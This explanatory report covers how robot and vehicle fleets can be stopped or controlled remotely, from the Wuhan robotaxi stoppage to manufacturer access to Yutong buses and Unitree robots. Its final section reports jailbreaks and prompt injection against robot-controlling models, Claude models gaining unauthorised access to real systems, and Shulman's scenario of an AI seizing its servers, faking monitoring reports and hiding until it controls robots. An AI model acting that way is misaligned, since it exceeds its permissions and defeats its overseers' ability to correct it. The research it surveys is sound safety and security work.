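The first explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a failure of the driving software because so many cars stopped together. The messages to passengers about the network support his view, though customer service staff often blame the network before anyone has investigated. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) considered both a communication fault and a software flaw possible. ifeng reports the lost link as fact but gives no source.

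The second explanation, which nobody has confirmed on the record, is that Baidu's own engineers stopped the cars. Carscoops attributes this to an unnamed source in Nikkei Asia's report, who said engineers had sent a command for vehicles to stop and collect data on the spot. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews (2026) describes the same claim as a preliminary finding of the investigation and adds that the engineers acted without permission.

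The cause remains unconfirmed, and no evidence of an attack has been published. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings, and NOWnews expected the final report by the end of May. By 23 July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and on 5 September FintecDaily reported that Baidu still had not.

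The two explanations call for different fixes. If a lost link stopped the cars, an outsider might be able to stop them again by blocking the link, and Baidu needs a better fallback. If engineers stopped them, the link was working and carried a command that stopped at least 100 cars. An intruder with the same access could send the same command, and a better fallback would not help. Baidu would instead need to require a second approval for commands to many cars at once, or limit how many cars one command can reach.

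### China's pause in permits

The government treated the stoppage as a problem for the whole industry. Three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, met officials from cities with robotaxis in April and called for safety reviews, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The same sources said that China had stopped issuing new licences for driverless (Level 4) vehicles. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Competitors could keep running the cars they already had.

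The review ended in late June, and by 23 July some cities had begun to issue permits again. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Baidu's service in Wuhan, which had stopped entirely on 1 April, returned more gradually. On 3 August ifeng's technology desk (2026) relayed a report that people could order cars in three districts. FintecDaily later described long waits in one of them, with no car accepting the order.

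ifeng reports that a draft national standard, completed on 16 June, requires a driving system to handle unstable communication or a failure of remote assistance with its onboard software. A car could comply by pulling over on its own, without finishing the trip. The rule would have addressed the stoppage in Wuhan if a lost link caused it.

### The power cut in San Francisco

Waymo's cars had caused a similar traffic jam three months earlier without any reported fault in Waymo's servers. In December 2025 a failure at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a junction with dead traffic lights as one where every driver must stop and take turns, but the cars sometimes sent a confirmation request to a remote assistant before they crossed.

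Normally these requests are spread over the day. During the power cut, cars all over the affected area reached dead traffic lights within the same few hours, and Waymo said its staff could not answer the spike in requests quickly enough. The Next Web reports that dozens of cars stopped and blocked streets. Tech Brew reports that the mobile phone network was also down, which would have delayed requests further. Waymo suspended the service and later changed the software so that its cars would cross junctions with dead lights more decisively.

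Waymo also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings probably went well. But requests for help from even a fairly small share of crossings can overwhelm the agents who answer them. Waymo later reported having 70 agents on duty, who could answer 140 requests a minute if each request took 30 seconds. There would be almost no queue at 130 requests a minute, but if 200 a minute arrived for ten minutes, 600 cars would be waiting at the end, and the last would wait more than four minutes.

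The Next Web contrasts Waymo, which has staff available remotely, with Baidu's "fully driverless" fleet, and argues that such staff make the difference between passengers being inconvenienced and being trapped. The San Francisco jam is evidence against this, since it formed partly because cars were waiting for remote staff. Cars cope better with a shortage of staff if they ask for help only when they need it.

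### Stopping a fleet by blocking its link

An attacker who cannot read or forge messages may still be able to stop robots. If each robot stops after 2 seconds without receiving a message, the attacker only has to block the link for longer than that.

The effect depends on where the attacker blocks the link. Suppose that 1,000 robots from the invented fleet are spread evenly over a city of 200 square kilometres, and that a jammer drowns out their radios within 500 metres. It covers 0.79 square kilometres, so it stops about

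1,000 × 0.79 ÷ 200 ≈ 4 robots

A flood of junk traffic that makes the operator's servers unreachable could stop all 10,000 robots in ten cities within a few seconds. Giving each robot SIM cards from two phone companies would help when one network fails, but not in this kind of attack, because both connections would lead to the same servers.

The Wuhan and San Francisco incidents show how much disruption follows when many cars stop at once, though neither is evidence that someone has attacked a fleet this way. In San Francisco, delayed answers were enough to stop the cars. The South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026), summarising Chinese commentary, notes that a safe stop can be the right response for one car but a danger to the city when dozens of cars stop together. Designers who test one vehicle at a time could easily miss this danger.

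Recovery can cause a second jam. If the invented fleet reconnects after an outage and 5% of the robots need a person to get them moving, 500 requests arrive at once. With 100 supervisors each spending two minutes per robot, the last robot waits about ten minutes, and some of the 500 will be standing on crossings while they wait.

An attacker who knows the robots' fallback can sometimes make them stop at a particular place by jamming them as they pass it, though the attacker cannot choose where they go. A fallback that sends drones home would also make their routes predictable.

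### Drones that resist jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested fallbacks more severely than any robotaxi service has. Both armies use small drones that a pilot steers into a target by live video, and both jam each other's radio links. A drone that stopped or returned home whenever it lost contact would be nearly useless there. Engineers have responded in two main ways.

Some drones avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link. The drone carries a spool of glass fibre about as thin as fishing line, which unwinds behind it as it flies. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone as pulses of light. A jammer cannot affect the link because the drone has no radio receiver, and the enemy cannot locate the drone or its pilot by their transmissions. Russian forces began using these drones widely in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed.

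Many of these drones carry 10 to 20 kilometres of cable, and the spool adds a kilogram or more, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. The fibre can snag on trees or break, and then the drone is lost. The fibre also leaves a trail on the ground that may lead back to the pilot. These drawbacks are tolerable for a weapon on a one-way flight, but they rule out a cable for a delivery robot in a city.

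The other method is onboard guidance. The pilot flies most of the way by radio and marks a target on the screen. Software on the drone then keeps that target in the centre of the picture and steers towards it for the last few hundred metres or more. The pilot is most likely to lose the link during this final stretch, because jammers often protect the target and hills and buildings block the signal to a low-flying drone. Some drones also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, so they can fly without GPS.

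Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that some drones in its attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes. If the SBU's account of its own secret operation is accurate, these drones' fallback was to finish the task without the link.

Onboard guidance is less reliable than a pilot in some respects. Smoke or a sudden turn can make the software lose the target, and it may follow a similar object instead. The pilot may also be unable to call off the attack once the link is gone. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can change course until the last moment, because jamming does not cut the link.

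### Who can still stop the machine

A robot that can work without its link keeps working when an attacker blocks the link, but its owner also loses a way to stop it. If someone hijacks a delivery robot and then disconnects it, the operator cannot send a stop command or revoke a permission. If an operator cut the link to halt an AI system that commands the fleet, the robots would still carry out the orders they already had.

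A robot that halts whenever it stops receiving the heartbeat signal has the opposite weakness. Its owner can always halt it by switching the signal off, but anyone with a jammer can also halt it by blocking the signal.

Designers can compromise between these two by giving each order a time limit. Suppose a robot may work for 20 minutes without contact and must then go to the nearest safe place and wait. An attacker would have to block its link for 20 minutes to stop it. Its owner would know that it would head for safety within 20 minutes of losing contact, although at 1.5 metres per second it could travel 1.8 kilometres in that time. A heavy robot in a crowd might need a limit of a few seconds, while a crop-spraying machine in an empty field could have an hour.

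The time limit works only if an intruder cannot remove it, so the timer belongs in the safety controller. That controller must also check the signature on each heartbeat itself, because a hijacked main computer could send fake ones.

A separate emergency-stop radio gives the owner a second link to the robot, and this link can have very little command authority if it can only stop the robot. If the button sends a stop command, a jammer can block it. If the button instead cuts off a steady signal that the robot needs in order to move, a jammer cannot keep the robot moving but can halt it at any time. The second design is safer for a machine that could crush someone. For a taxi in the middle lane of a ring road, it is safe only if the taxi can still reach the hard shoulder before it stops.

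## Remote access kept by manufacturers, and government limits on it

A manufacturer that can update a machine's software after selling it can stop the machine without breaking in. In October 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, reported that the Chinese company Yutong had this kind of access to one of its electric buses. People drive these buses, but like a connected robot, each has a modem, a link to the maker's servers and software that the maker can replace. Some governments restrict such links according to the maker's country, while others rely on technical requirements for every maker.

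### Why makers keep a connection

Makers mainly want access for diagnosis, repair and updates, and their customers usually want them to have it. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, explain that operators use data on a bus's position and condition to replace parts before they fail. Over-the-air updates also let a maker fix faults without taking the bus out of service. According to Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* (2025), Chinese makers also want access because remote service partly makes up for their lack of workshops in Europe, where they have only a few.

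Manufacturers also use remote access to prevent theft. OKDiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* cites OnStar, a General Motors service that can stop a stolen car from restarting, or slow it to idle speed while the brakes and steering keep working. Such locks also work across borders. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some ended up in Chechnya, where the thieves could not start them because someone had locked them remotely.

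### Misuse by a company, its staff or its government

A company could use the same lock on a machine that nobody had stolen, for example in a dispute over payment. It could also send an update that makes the machine slower or less capable.

A member of staff could also misuse remote access. In 2010 a man who had lost his job at a car dealer in Austin, Texas, logged in with a former colleague's account and disabled more than 100 customers' cars or set off their horns. He did this through devices the dealer had installed to enforce loan payments.

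A government could order a company to use its remote access. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, which is one reason Western governments worry about Chinese makers in particular. The law does not prove that anyone has given Yutong or Unitree such an order.

Signature checks do not protect the owner in any of these cases, because the maker holds the genuine signing key. The maker still cannot stop a bus through a channel that only reads fault codes, but might be able to through one that replaces the software in the bus's power system.

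### Ruter's tests in the mountain

Ruter tested a brand-new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, where the rock kept out external signals. The testers wanted to know whether the cameras could send pictures out of the bus, and whether someone outside could interfere with its operation.

According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, but the VDL bus could not. Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics, including access to the control system for the battery and power supply, through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. The cameras on the buses had no internet connection, so there was no risk of them transmitting pictures.

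Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable, but it does not describe a test in which anyone did so from outside. The shutdown is therefore an inference from the access Ruter found, though a reasonable one, since an electric bus cannot run without its power supply. MTV Uutiset's Finnish report *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* says that, according to the Norwegians, nobody could use the connection to steer a bus into an accident. *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down remotely* (Thubron, 2025) reproduces a social media post claiming that Yutong could "remotely detonate" its buses, but nothing in Ruter's published findings supports this.

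The testers also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies used. The platform's provider fixed the flaws after the testers reported them. An outsider might have used them to misuse the maker's access, so the danger did not come only from Yutong or the Chinese government.

The comparison between the two buses is weak evidence about Chinese makers. The tests showed that a new connected bus had an access route that an older one lacked, but not whether a new European bus would have had one too. Nahverkehrspraxis asks why Ruter did not test a modern European bus with online functions, and Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* notes that the new Mercedes eIntouro also accepts over-the-air updates.

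### What Yutong denied

Yutong told the Berliner Zeitung that remote control of its buses was "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus reports that the company said the communication unit had no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. The company also said updates need the operator's explicit approval and change only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions.

This does not fully answer Ruter, which had not claimed that Yutong could steer or brake a bus. They disagree about remote access to the battery and power supply. Ruter's finding is wrong if updates reach only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. If the finding is right, Yutong could stop a bus without any connection to its accelerator. Neither side has published enough technical detail to settle this.

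Customer approval might not prevent unwanted updates either. Yutong says it notifies customers and waits for them to confirm, but does not say whether the bus itself would reject an unconfirmed update. If only Yutong's servers enforce the rule, the company or an intruder in its servers could install an update without approval.

Yutong also said that worried customers could remove the SIM card, or cut power to the communication unit, without affecting normal driving. Breivik and Tjomsland, the latter of whom is part of the project behind the tests, write that the testers never demonstrated removing the SIM card and had only proposed isolating the whole communication module. Modern vehicles may also be accessible through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, satellite signals or a SIM built into a chip. Ruter was more optimistic about this bus because it had found only one route from outside to the critical functions.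 Norwegian researchers planned further tests for autumn 2026.

Disconnecting a bus also has drawbacks. Some Finnish operators have cut the connections on their Yutong buses, MTV Uutiset reports, and a manager at Helsinki's transport authority warned that this disables remote diagnosis and may affect warranty repairs. About a quarter of the authority's buses are Yutongs.

### The tunnel in the Go1

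Unitree's Go1, a four-legged robot launched in 2021, had a more direct form of remote access. In March 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who later published UniPwn, reported that the Go1 automatically connected to a remote-access service called CloudSail whenever it was online. This kind of connection, called a tunnel, lets someone outside reach a machine behind a home or office router. The user manual did not mention the tunnel.

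Anyone with the service's management key could list the connected robots and open a tunnel to one. They could then watch through its cameras, drive it through its web page, or log in to its computer with a default password. The researchers obtained the key and found records of about 1,900 devices, some on university networks in the United States and elsewhere.

The group AHA! recorded the flaw in Unitree's Go1 robot as an undocumented backdoor. Unitree called it a security vulnerability and said that hackers had illegally obtained the key to a third party's service. The company changed the key and shut down the tunnel service in late March 2025. It said that it had stopped making the Go1 about two years earlier and that its later robots used a more secure design.

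The tunnel is strong evidence that Unitree had enough access to take control of its robots remotely. The evidence about Unitree's intent is much weaker. An engineer might have left the service in place to help customers with faults, and a spy would probably not have chosen a service whose key strangers could obtain. But even if its purpose was innocent, Unitree could easily have told customers about the tunnel, and because it didn't, they couldn't protect themselves. Makris and Finisterre published no evidence that Unitree had used the tunnel to watch or move a customer's robot.

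### What the G1 sent, and how often

The telemetry from Unitree's G1 humanoid is an example of remote access to a robot's data rather than control of its movement. In September 2025 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded what one G1 sent over ten minutes. Within five seconds of starting up, the robot connected to two servers, which they describe as Chinese infrastructure. One received reports on the robot's condition, and the other belonged to the update system. Every 300 seconds the robot sent a message of about 4.6 kilobytes containing battery readings, the body's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of active software services, and processor and memory use. It did not notify its user or ask for consent.

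Their abstract describes this as continuously sending data from several kinds of sensor. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, goes further and says that the data included sound and pictures. However, the paper he wrote with Makris and Finisterre says that their limited inspection could not confirm this. They saw sound, video and laser scans circulating inside the robot, along with software for streaming video to Amazon's cloud, so the robot was probably capable of sending video.

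Their figures for the amount of data also conflict. A message of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds is an average of

4,600 × 8 ÷ 300 ≈ 123 bits per second

or about 1.3 megabytes a day. Yet they also report that the connection for condition reports carried about 1.03 megabits per second, more than 8,000 times as much. At that rate the robot would send about 11 gigabytes a day, enough for compressed video. They do not explain the difference, so another team would need to repeat the measurement over a longer period. Mayoral-Vilches also has a commercial interest in the result, because his company develops the security AI that the paper recommends as a defence.

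Even the small messages reveal information about the owner, such as when and how hard the robot is working. Maintenance engineers would want most of this data, so the contents are not evidence of spying. The update connection could matter more for controlling the robot's movement, but the researchers did not test whether Unitree could use it without the owner's agreement. In late September 2025 Unitree promised in general terms to fix security and network problems, but its statement left unclear what the robots upload.

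### The American rule on connected vehicles

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department finalised a rule restricting vehicle technology from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction, without waiting for evidence of misuse.

| What the rule restricts | What it includes | From |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs that connect the car to the outside world, and programs that can drive it without constant human supervision | Model year 2027 |
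| Hardware | Modems, antennas and other parts for mobile, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite links | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |
| New connected cars | Cars sold by makers under Chinese or Russian control | Model year 2027 |

The rule mainly restricts the control channel and the driving software. It does not ban Chinese batteries, brakes or lidar sensors as such. It covers only passenger vehicles for public roads weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), so it would not apply to a Yutong city bus, a sidewalk delivery robot or a humanoid robot.

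A company can apply for permission to make a sale that the rule forbids. The Commerce Department refused Polestar's application in June 2026, according to Blaze Media's *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (2026), an opinion column. Polestar is based in Sweden but controlled by interests linked to the Chinese carmaker Geely and its founder, Li Shufu. It may sell its remaining older cars and service those already on the road, but it may not introduce cars from model year 2027. Building the cars in America would not have avoided the ban, because the rule also depends on who controls the maker.

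Geely also owns Zeekr, which builds the vehicle for Waymo's new robotaxi, the Ojai. Waymo can use the vehicle because, it says, Zeekr supplies nothing that the rule restricts. The vehicles arrive without connectivity hardware or self-driving sensors, and Waymo installs its own equipment and software in Mesa, Arizona. Waymo says that Zeekr cannot communicate with the finished cars or send them updates, and does not receive passenger data or Waymo's source code.

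If Waymo's description is correct, removing the radios takes away Zeekr's own remote channel, but it does not prove that the remaining electronics are harmless. Hidden code could still make a brake controller malfunction at a set time or speed, although nobody at Zeekr could trigger this by radio. Waymo says its vehicles undergo rigorous security audits. According to Blaze Media, a television report in October 2026 did not establish whether anyone independent had tested the complete vehicle's hardware, or whether any results were public. Missy Cummings, who researches autonomous vehicles at George Mason University, has called for an independent examination.

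The Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026, a bill from Senators Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican, would restrict vehicles made in China as well as their connected technology. It passed the Senate Commerce Committee in July but stalled in September, when Senator Rand Paul objected to a 15% limit on Chinese ownership of a carmaker. Passive Chinese investors own nearly 20% of Mercedes-Benz, a German company, so it is hard to tell a carmaker's country from its shareholders.

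### Foreign drones

On 22 December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, added drones and critical drone components made in any foreign country to its list of security risks. New models on the list cannot get the approval they need for sale in the United States. People may still fly drones they own, and shops may still sell models the FCC had already approved. In January 2026 the FCC exempted some drones until the start of 2027, including models cleared by the Defense Department and those with enough American content.

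The FCC's list affects the Chinese company DJI most, because DJI dominates the market, but the list also covers drones from allied countries. A separate, narrower law, the American Security Drone Act of 2023, bans federal agencies from buying Chinese drones.

Banning only new models makes the change easier for farmers and police forces, who can keep using their existing drones. But it does little about the immediate risk, because if a maker can already send harmful updates to those drones, the ban will not stop it.

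### How other countries responded

China applied similar reasoning to an American company in 2021, when its military barred Teslas from some of its sites because of their cameras.

Britain relied on checks of how Yutong updates its buses. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises the government's position, which is that about 600 of England's 30,000 buses are Yutongs and that workshops install their updates, rather than Yutong doing so remotely. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that a British investigation concluded in January that someone could technically disable the buses remotely. Both can be true, because a bus can still have a mobile connection even if a workshop installs its updates.

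EY, a consultancy hired by the Danish transport company Movia, found no documented reason to single out Chinese buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026). But EY used questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, so it could not have found a hidden connection. Movia still plans to tighten its security and wants clearer contract terms on remote access and updates, according to Hemmer-Hansen's *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (2026). Singapore ordered 100 more Yutong buses. Its transport ministry had said in January 2026 that manufacturers had assured it the existing buses could not receive remote commands, and that independent assessments were under way.

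Norway has proposed guidance on buying public buses, but no ban. Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), a consultation paper from the transport ministry, recommends buying from several makers and countries, with a substantial share of buses coming from countries with which Norway cooperates on security. Under the proposal, a county could buy a bus that does not meet the zero-emission rule if no suitable electric bus is available.

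### Bans by country or tests for everyone

The Norwegian ministry accepts that modern buses generally have these weaknesses and considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would attack through their own vehicle brands. It still wants limits by country because technical tests cannot eliminate the risks. Testers may miss a backdoor, and the next update may add one. A foreign government could also pressure Norway by withholding spare parts or service.

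The share of a fleet that one maker or government could stop matters as much as the chance of an attack. Norway's roads authority expects that, without new measures, about 60% of the country's buses will come from countries outside its security partnerships by 2033. In the invented fleet of 10,000 robots, buying 2,500 from each of four makers would mean that no single maker could stop more than a quarter of the fleet. But if all four answered to the same government, that government might still be able to stop every robot, which is the best argument for considering a maker's country as well as the company itself.

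The argument against bans is that a vehicle's country of origin doesn't reliably predict whether outsiders can gain access to it. The Jeep whose brakes researchers disabled remotely and the Tesla that Hughes moved from another state were both American, so a ban on Chinese vehicles would not have prevented either incident. Thubron reports that Jeppe Gaard, Movia's chief operating officer, told NBC News that any electric vehicle whose software can be accessed online can in principle be deactivated remotely. Bans also cost money. Movia estimated that choosing European over Chinese electric buses in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year.

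Tests are therefore the better way to find out what access a machine allows, if they cover every supplier and examine the actual machine. But they don't reliably predict what a company or government will do with that access in a crisis. Limiting the share of machines from one country addresses that risk more directly, and it costs less than a complete ban.

Testing also has to continue after the sale. Ruter is building a system that delays signals to the bus so that its staff can examine updates before they reach it. This may be difficult because, according to Breivik and Tjomsland, the maker encrypts the updates and does not let outsiders inspect them. Ruter could see that an update was waiting but not know what it would do. Buyers could require makers to disclose what each update does, and could insist that machines accept only updates signed by both the maker and the owner. The owner could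 then refuse a suspicious update, but could not remove code that was already in the machine on delivery.

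## When an AI system in the data centre gives the commands

A robot that accepts only updates signed by both its maker and its owner still obeys its owner's servers, where an AI system may be choosing the commands. Someone might trick that AI into giving harmful commands, as researchers have done with the AI in real robots. Someone might also use a different AI to break into other people's robots, and researchers have used AI to find ways into several robot models. An AI system might also command robots against the wishes of the company that runs it, though this has so far only been forecast.

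### Tricking the AI that directs a robot

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a wording that gets a model to comply anyway. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested whether jailbreaks also work on models that control robots. Their program, RoboPAIR, uses one language model to write a request, a second to score the target model's answer, and a third to check that the robot has the functions the answer requires. The program uses the scores to revise its request, up to ten times.

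The researchers tried it on three systems. The first was Dolphins, an NVIDIA model that plans driving from video. The second was the Jackal, a small wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, which they connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o as a planner. The third was Unitree's four-legged Go2, which passed spoken requests to a remote OpenAI model, probably GPT-3.5. They tried five times to get each system to do each of seven harmful tasks, such as running into a person.

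| System | Plain request | Two fixed rewordings | RoboPAIR | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 of 35 | 35 and 33 of 35 | 35 of 35 | A written plan for dangerous driving |
| Jackal | 1 of 35 | 32 and 30 of 35 | 35 of 35 | Actions towards the harmful goal, such as finding a target |
| Go2 | 3 of 35 | 34 and 31 of 35 | 35 of 35 | The robot physically did what the request described |

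Only the Go2's score is clear evidence of physical movement, and the movements were simple. To "deliver a bomb", the robot walked forward one metre and sat down. The researchers also got the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into anything in its path. They could do this because Unitree had included that switch among the functions the language model could use.

The fixed rewordings did almost as well as RoboPAIR without needing a clever program. Robey and colleagues explain that whether a movement is harmful depends on the situation. Walking forward is harmless unless somebody is in the way, and a model given only the words of a request cannot detect that. Training the model to refuse more requests would therefore help a robot less than it helps a chatbot. Checking the movement itself, close to the motors, would help more.

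The researchers sent requests to the Go2 through Unitree's phone app, as its owner would. They misused a robot they were allowed to command, so this was not remote takeover, and a stranger would first have needed access to the app or to the robot's microphone. The OpenAI models they attacked are several generations old, so we cannot infer from the perfect scores how today's models would do.

### Instructions hidden in what a robot sees and reads

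A stranger can command a robot without the owner's app if the robot picks up instructions from its surroundings. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that the model will read as part of its work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists the ways such instructions can reach a robot's model, including signs in front of the camera, overheard speech, web pages, the robot's stored memory and messages from other AI agents. Each of these is a control channel, and encrypting the radio link protects none of them. Unlike a sign, which affects only robots that pass it, a web page can reach any robot whose model looks it up.

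*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that in 2025 Burbano and colleagues placed specially designed cues in the surroundings of drones and vehicles to mislead the models steering them. Also in 2025, Jones and colleagues used jailbreaks to gain complete control of robots that run on vision-language-action models. This is more worrying than misleading a planner, because an action model produces the movements itself and is not restricted to a list of functions. A separate safety controller could still limit those movements.

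The effect of an injected text can vary a lot from task to task. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes tests in a simulated household, where the same text succeeded at a rate of 0.50 on one task and 0.90 on another. In a task that involved setting out a plate, a bowl and a mug, the robot always resumed its work after the attack but could no longer place the mug, so it completed two-thirds of the task in all five runs. In another task, the attack accidentally helped. The injected text mentioned an egg that the robot needed, and the robot finished the task in four runs out of five, compared with one in five without the attack. That result overstates the robot's success, because the simulator let it slice an egg it had already broken.

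Attackers can also use false information to stop a robot. *AuthGuard-R* cites research in which plausible but false warnings kept a robot stopped or distracted. The robot's link works normally during such an attack, so a heartbeat timer would not detect it.

### From a tricked model to a moving robot

Published success rates for these attacks are often too high as estimates of physical danger. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the model must accept the harmful request, produce a plan that would achieve it, and have a robot that can carry the plan out. Most jailbreak studies measure only the acceptance. Suppose that a model accepts 90% of harmful requests, 70% of the resulting plans would work, and the robot can carry out 60% of those. The physical success rate is then

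0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.38

or 38%, although a study that counted refusals would report 90%. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) avoids this mistake by counting separately how many requests get past the model's defences and how many of those have the intended effect in a simulator.

The evidence is less clear on how hard the attacks are to carry out. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), another survey, says that methods such as RoboPAIR need a lot of computing and significant access to the target model. This doesn't fit the Go2 experiment well, because Robey and colleagues could only send that robot requests, and RoboPAIR needed at most ten rounds. However, they first got the robot to reveal its hidden instructions, and they prepared their requests on another copy of the model.

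### Using AI to break into robots

In 2025 Mayoral-Vilches ran an AI agent for security testing on the computer of a Unitree G1 humanoid and directed it at Unitree's servers. Most attacks on fleets go from the servers to the robots, but this one started from the robot. A robot already has a trusted connection to its maker and the credentials for it. The agent listed the robot's connections, found a private key that any program on the robot could read, and drew up a plan of attack.

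According to the shorter account by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attack went no further because the server that collects the robots' reports refused an anonymous login, and the researchers did not run the login that the agent had prepared with the robot's credentials. Mayoral-Vilches writes that "no systems were tampered with" and concludes that the age of autonomous robotic cyber warfare has arrived. The experiment falls well short of showing this, because the agent found weaknesses and prepared to use them but did not get into a server or move a robot.

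In a March 2026 study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the same kind of agent only the product names of three consumer robots. The agent found 38 flaws while working under human supervision.

| Robot | Flaws | What the team confirmed | What it only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawn mower | 9 | Root access to one mower; the ability to send commands to any of 267 connected mowers through the maker's server | What those commands could make a customer's mower do |
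| Hypershell powered exoskeleton | 12 | Bluetooth commands accepted from anyone in range | That a software error could reverse the motors |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | 16 commands accepted without authentication, including motor control and changes of direction | That an attacker could turn off the suction and drop the robot from a window |

The window cleaner is the best evidence here that AI can help a stranger operate a robot's motors, though the attacker would have to be within about 70 metres. The mower's flaws were in a server and an attacker could use them from anywhere, but the researchers do not report moving a customer's mower.

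They also claim that finding these flaws would previously have taken months of specialist research, and that anyone with the right AI tools can now do it. Their figures support a weaker claim. The agent was three to five times faster than experts, though they say these timings were not controlled measurements. A separate team working without the agent got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. The people who supervised the agent were not beginners, and one of the authors, Olivier Laflamme, later found the UniBLEed flaws. AI probably saves a skilled attacker a good deal of time, but the study did not test how much it helps an unskilled one.

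Defenders can use AI too. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that a defence called RIS cut an AI attacker's success rate from 79% to 14% on the G1 and from 75% to 8% on the Hookii mower. Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches's company, developed both the attacking agent and the defence, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

### Project Fetch and the intrusions of 2026

An intruder who gets into an unfamiliar robot still has to learn how to operate it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) provides evidence about that step, although it didn't involve a break-in. In August 2025 Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each team to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Anthropic's AI model Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed,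 the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors.

Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude nearly caused an accident when it told the robot to walk at 1 metre per second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than 5 metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off.

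Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human programmers (*Project Fetch*, 2026). A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took under 10 minutes in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It still could not control the ball well enough to bring it back. Ilie and colleagues gave the model a wired connection and permission, so their result shows how quickly an AI can learn to use a robot once it has access, but not whether it could gain access by itself.

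Other tests have shown that AI agents can get into computers without authorisation. Anthropic published a summary alongside the work by Ilie and colleagues that lists four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. These incidents are better evidence of what AI agents can do than a practice exercise, because the systems were real and no criminal was directing the models. Anthropic's summary describes access to computers but does not mention any physical machine moving.

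An AI-led robot intrusion is plausible because AI agents have broken into real servers and an AI agent has learned to operate a robot in minutes. Nobody has publicly shown one agent doing both without human help.

### Shulman's argument that computers would fall first

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term risks of AI, how AI systems might take power from people. Shulman answered that robots would come late in the sequence. If an AI openly used robots to hurt people, it would be doing something its developers had trained it not to do, and they would correct it. It could therefore act openly only after their means of correction had failed. Those means are the software that trains the AI, the tools that examine its reasoning and the programs that limit what it may do online, all of which run on computers.

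He therefore thinks the decisive event would be an AI taking over the servers it runs on, or leaving hidden weaknesses in software that its developers had asked it to write. It could then change the software that monitors it so that staff kept receiving good reports. But people could still destroy the servers, and the few sites large enough to run such an AI are easy to identify. So the AI would have a strong reason to stay hidden while people built more robots and factories with its help. They might find out only when a largely automated army disobeyed an order.

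Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI root access to all the robots. Shulman replied that by then AI systems would have designed the robots' software to be vulnerable "from the bottom up", including whatever stood between the AI and the motors.

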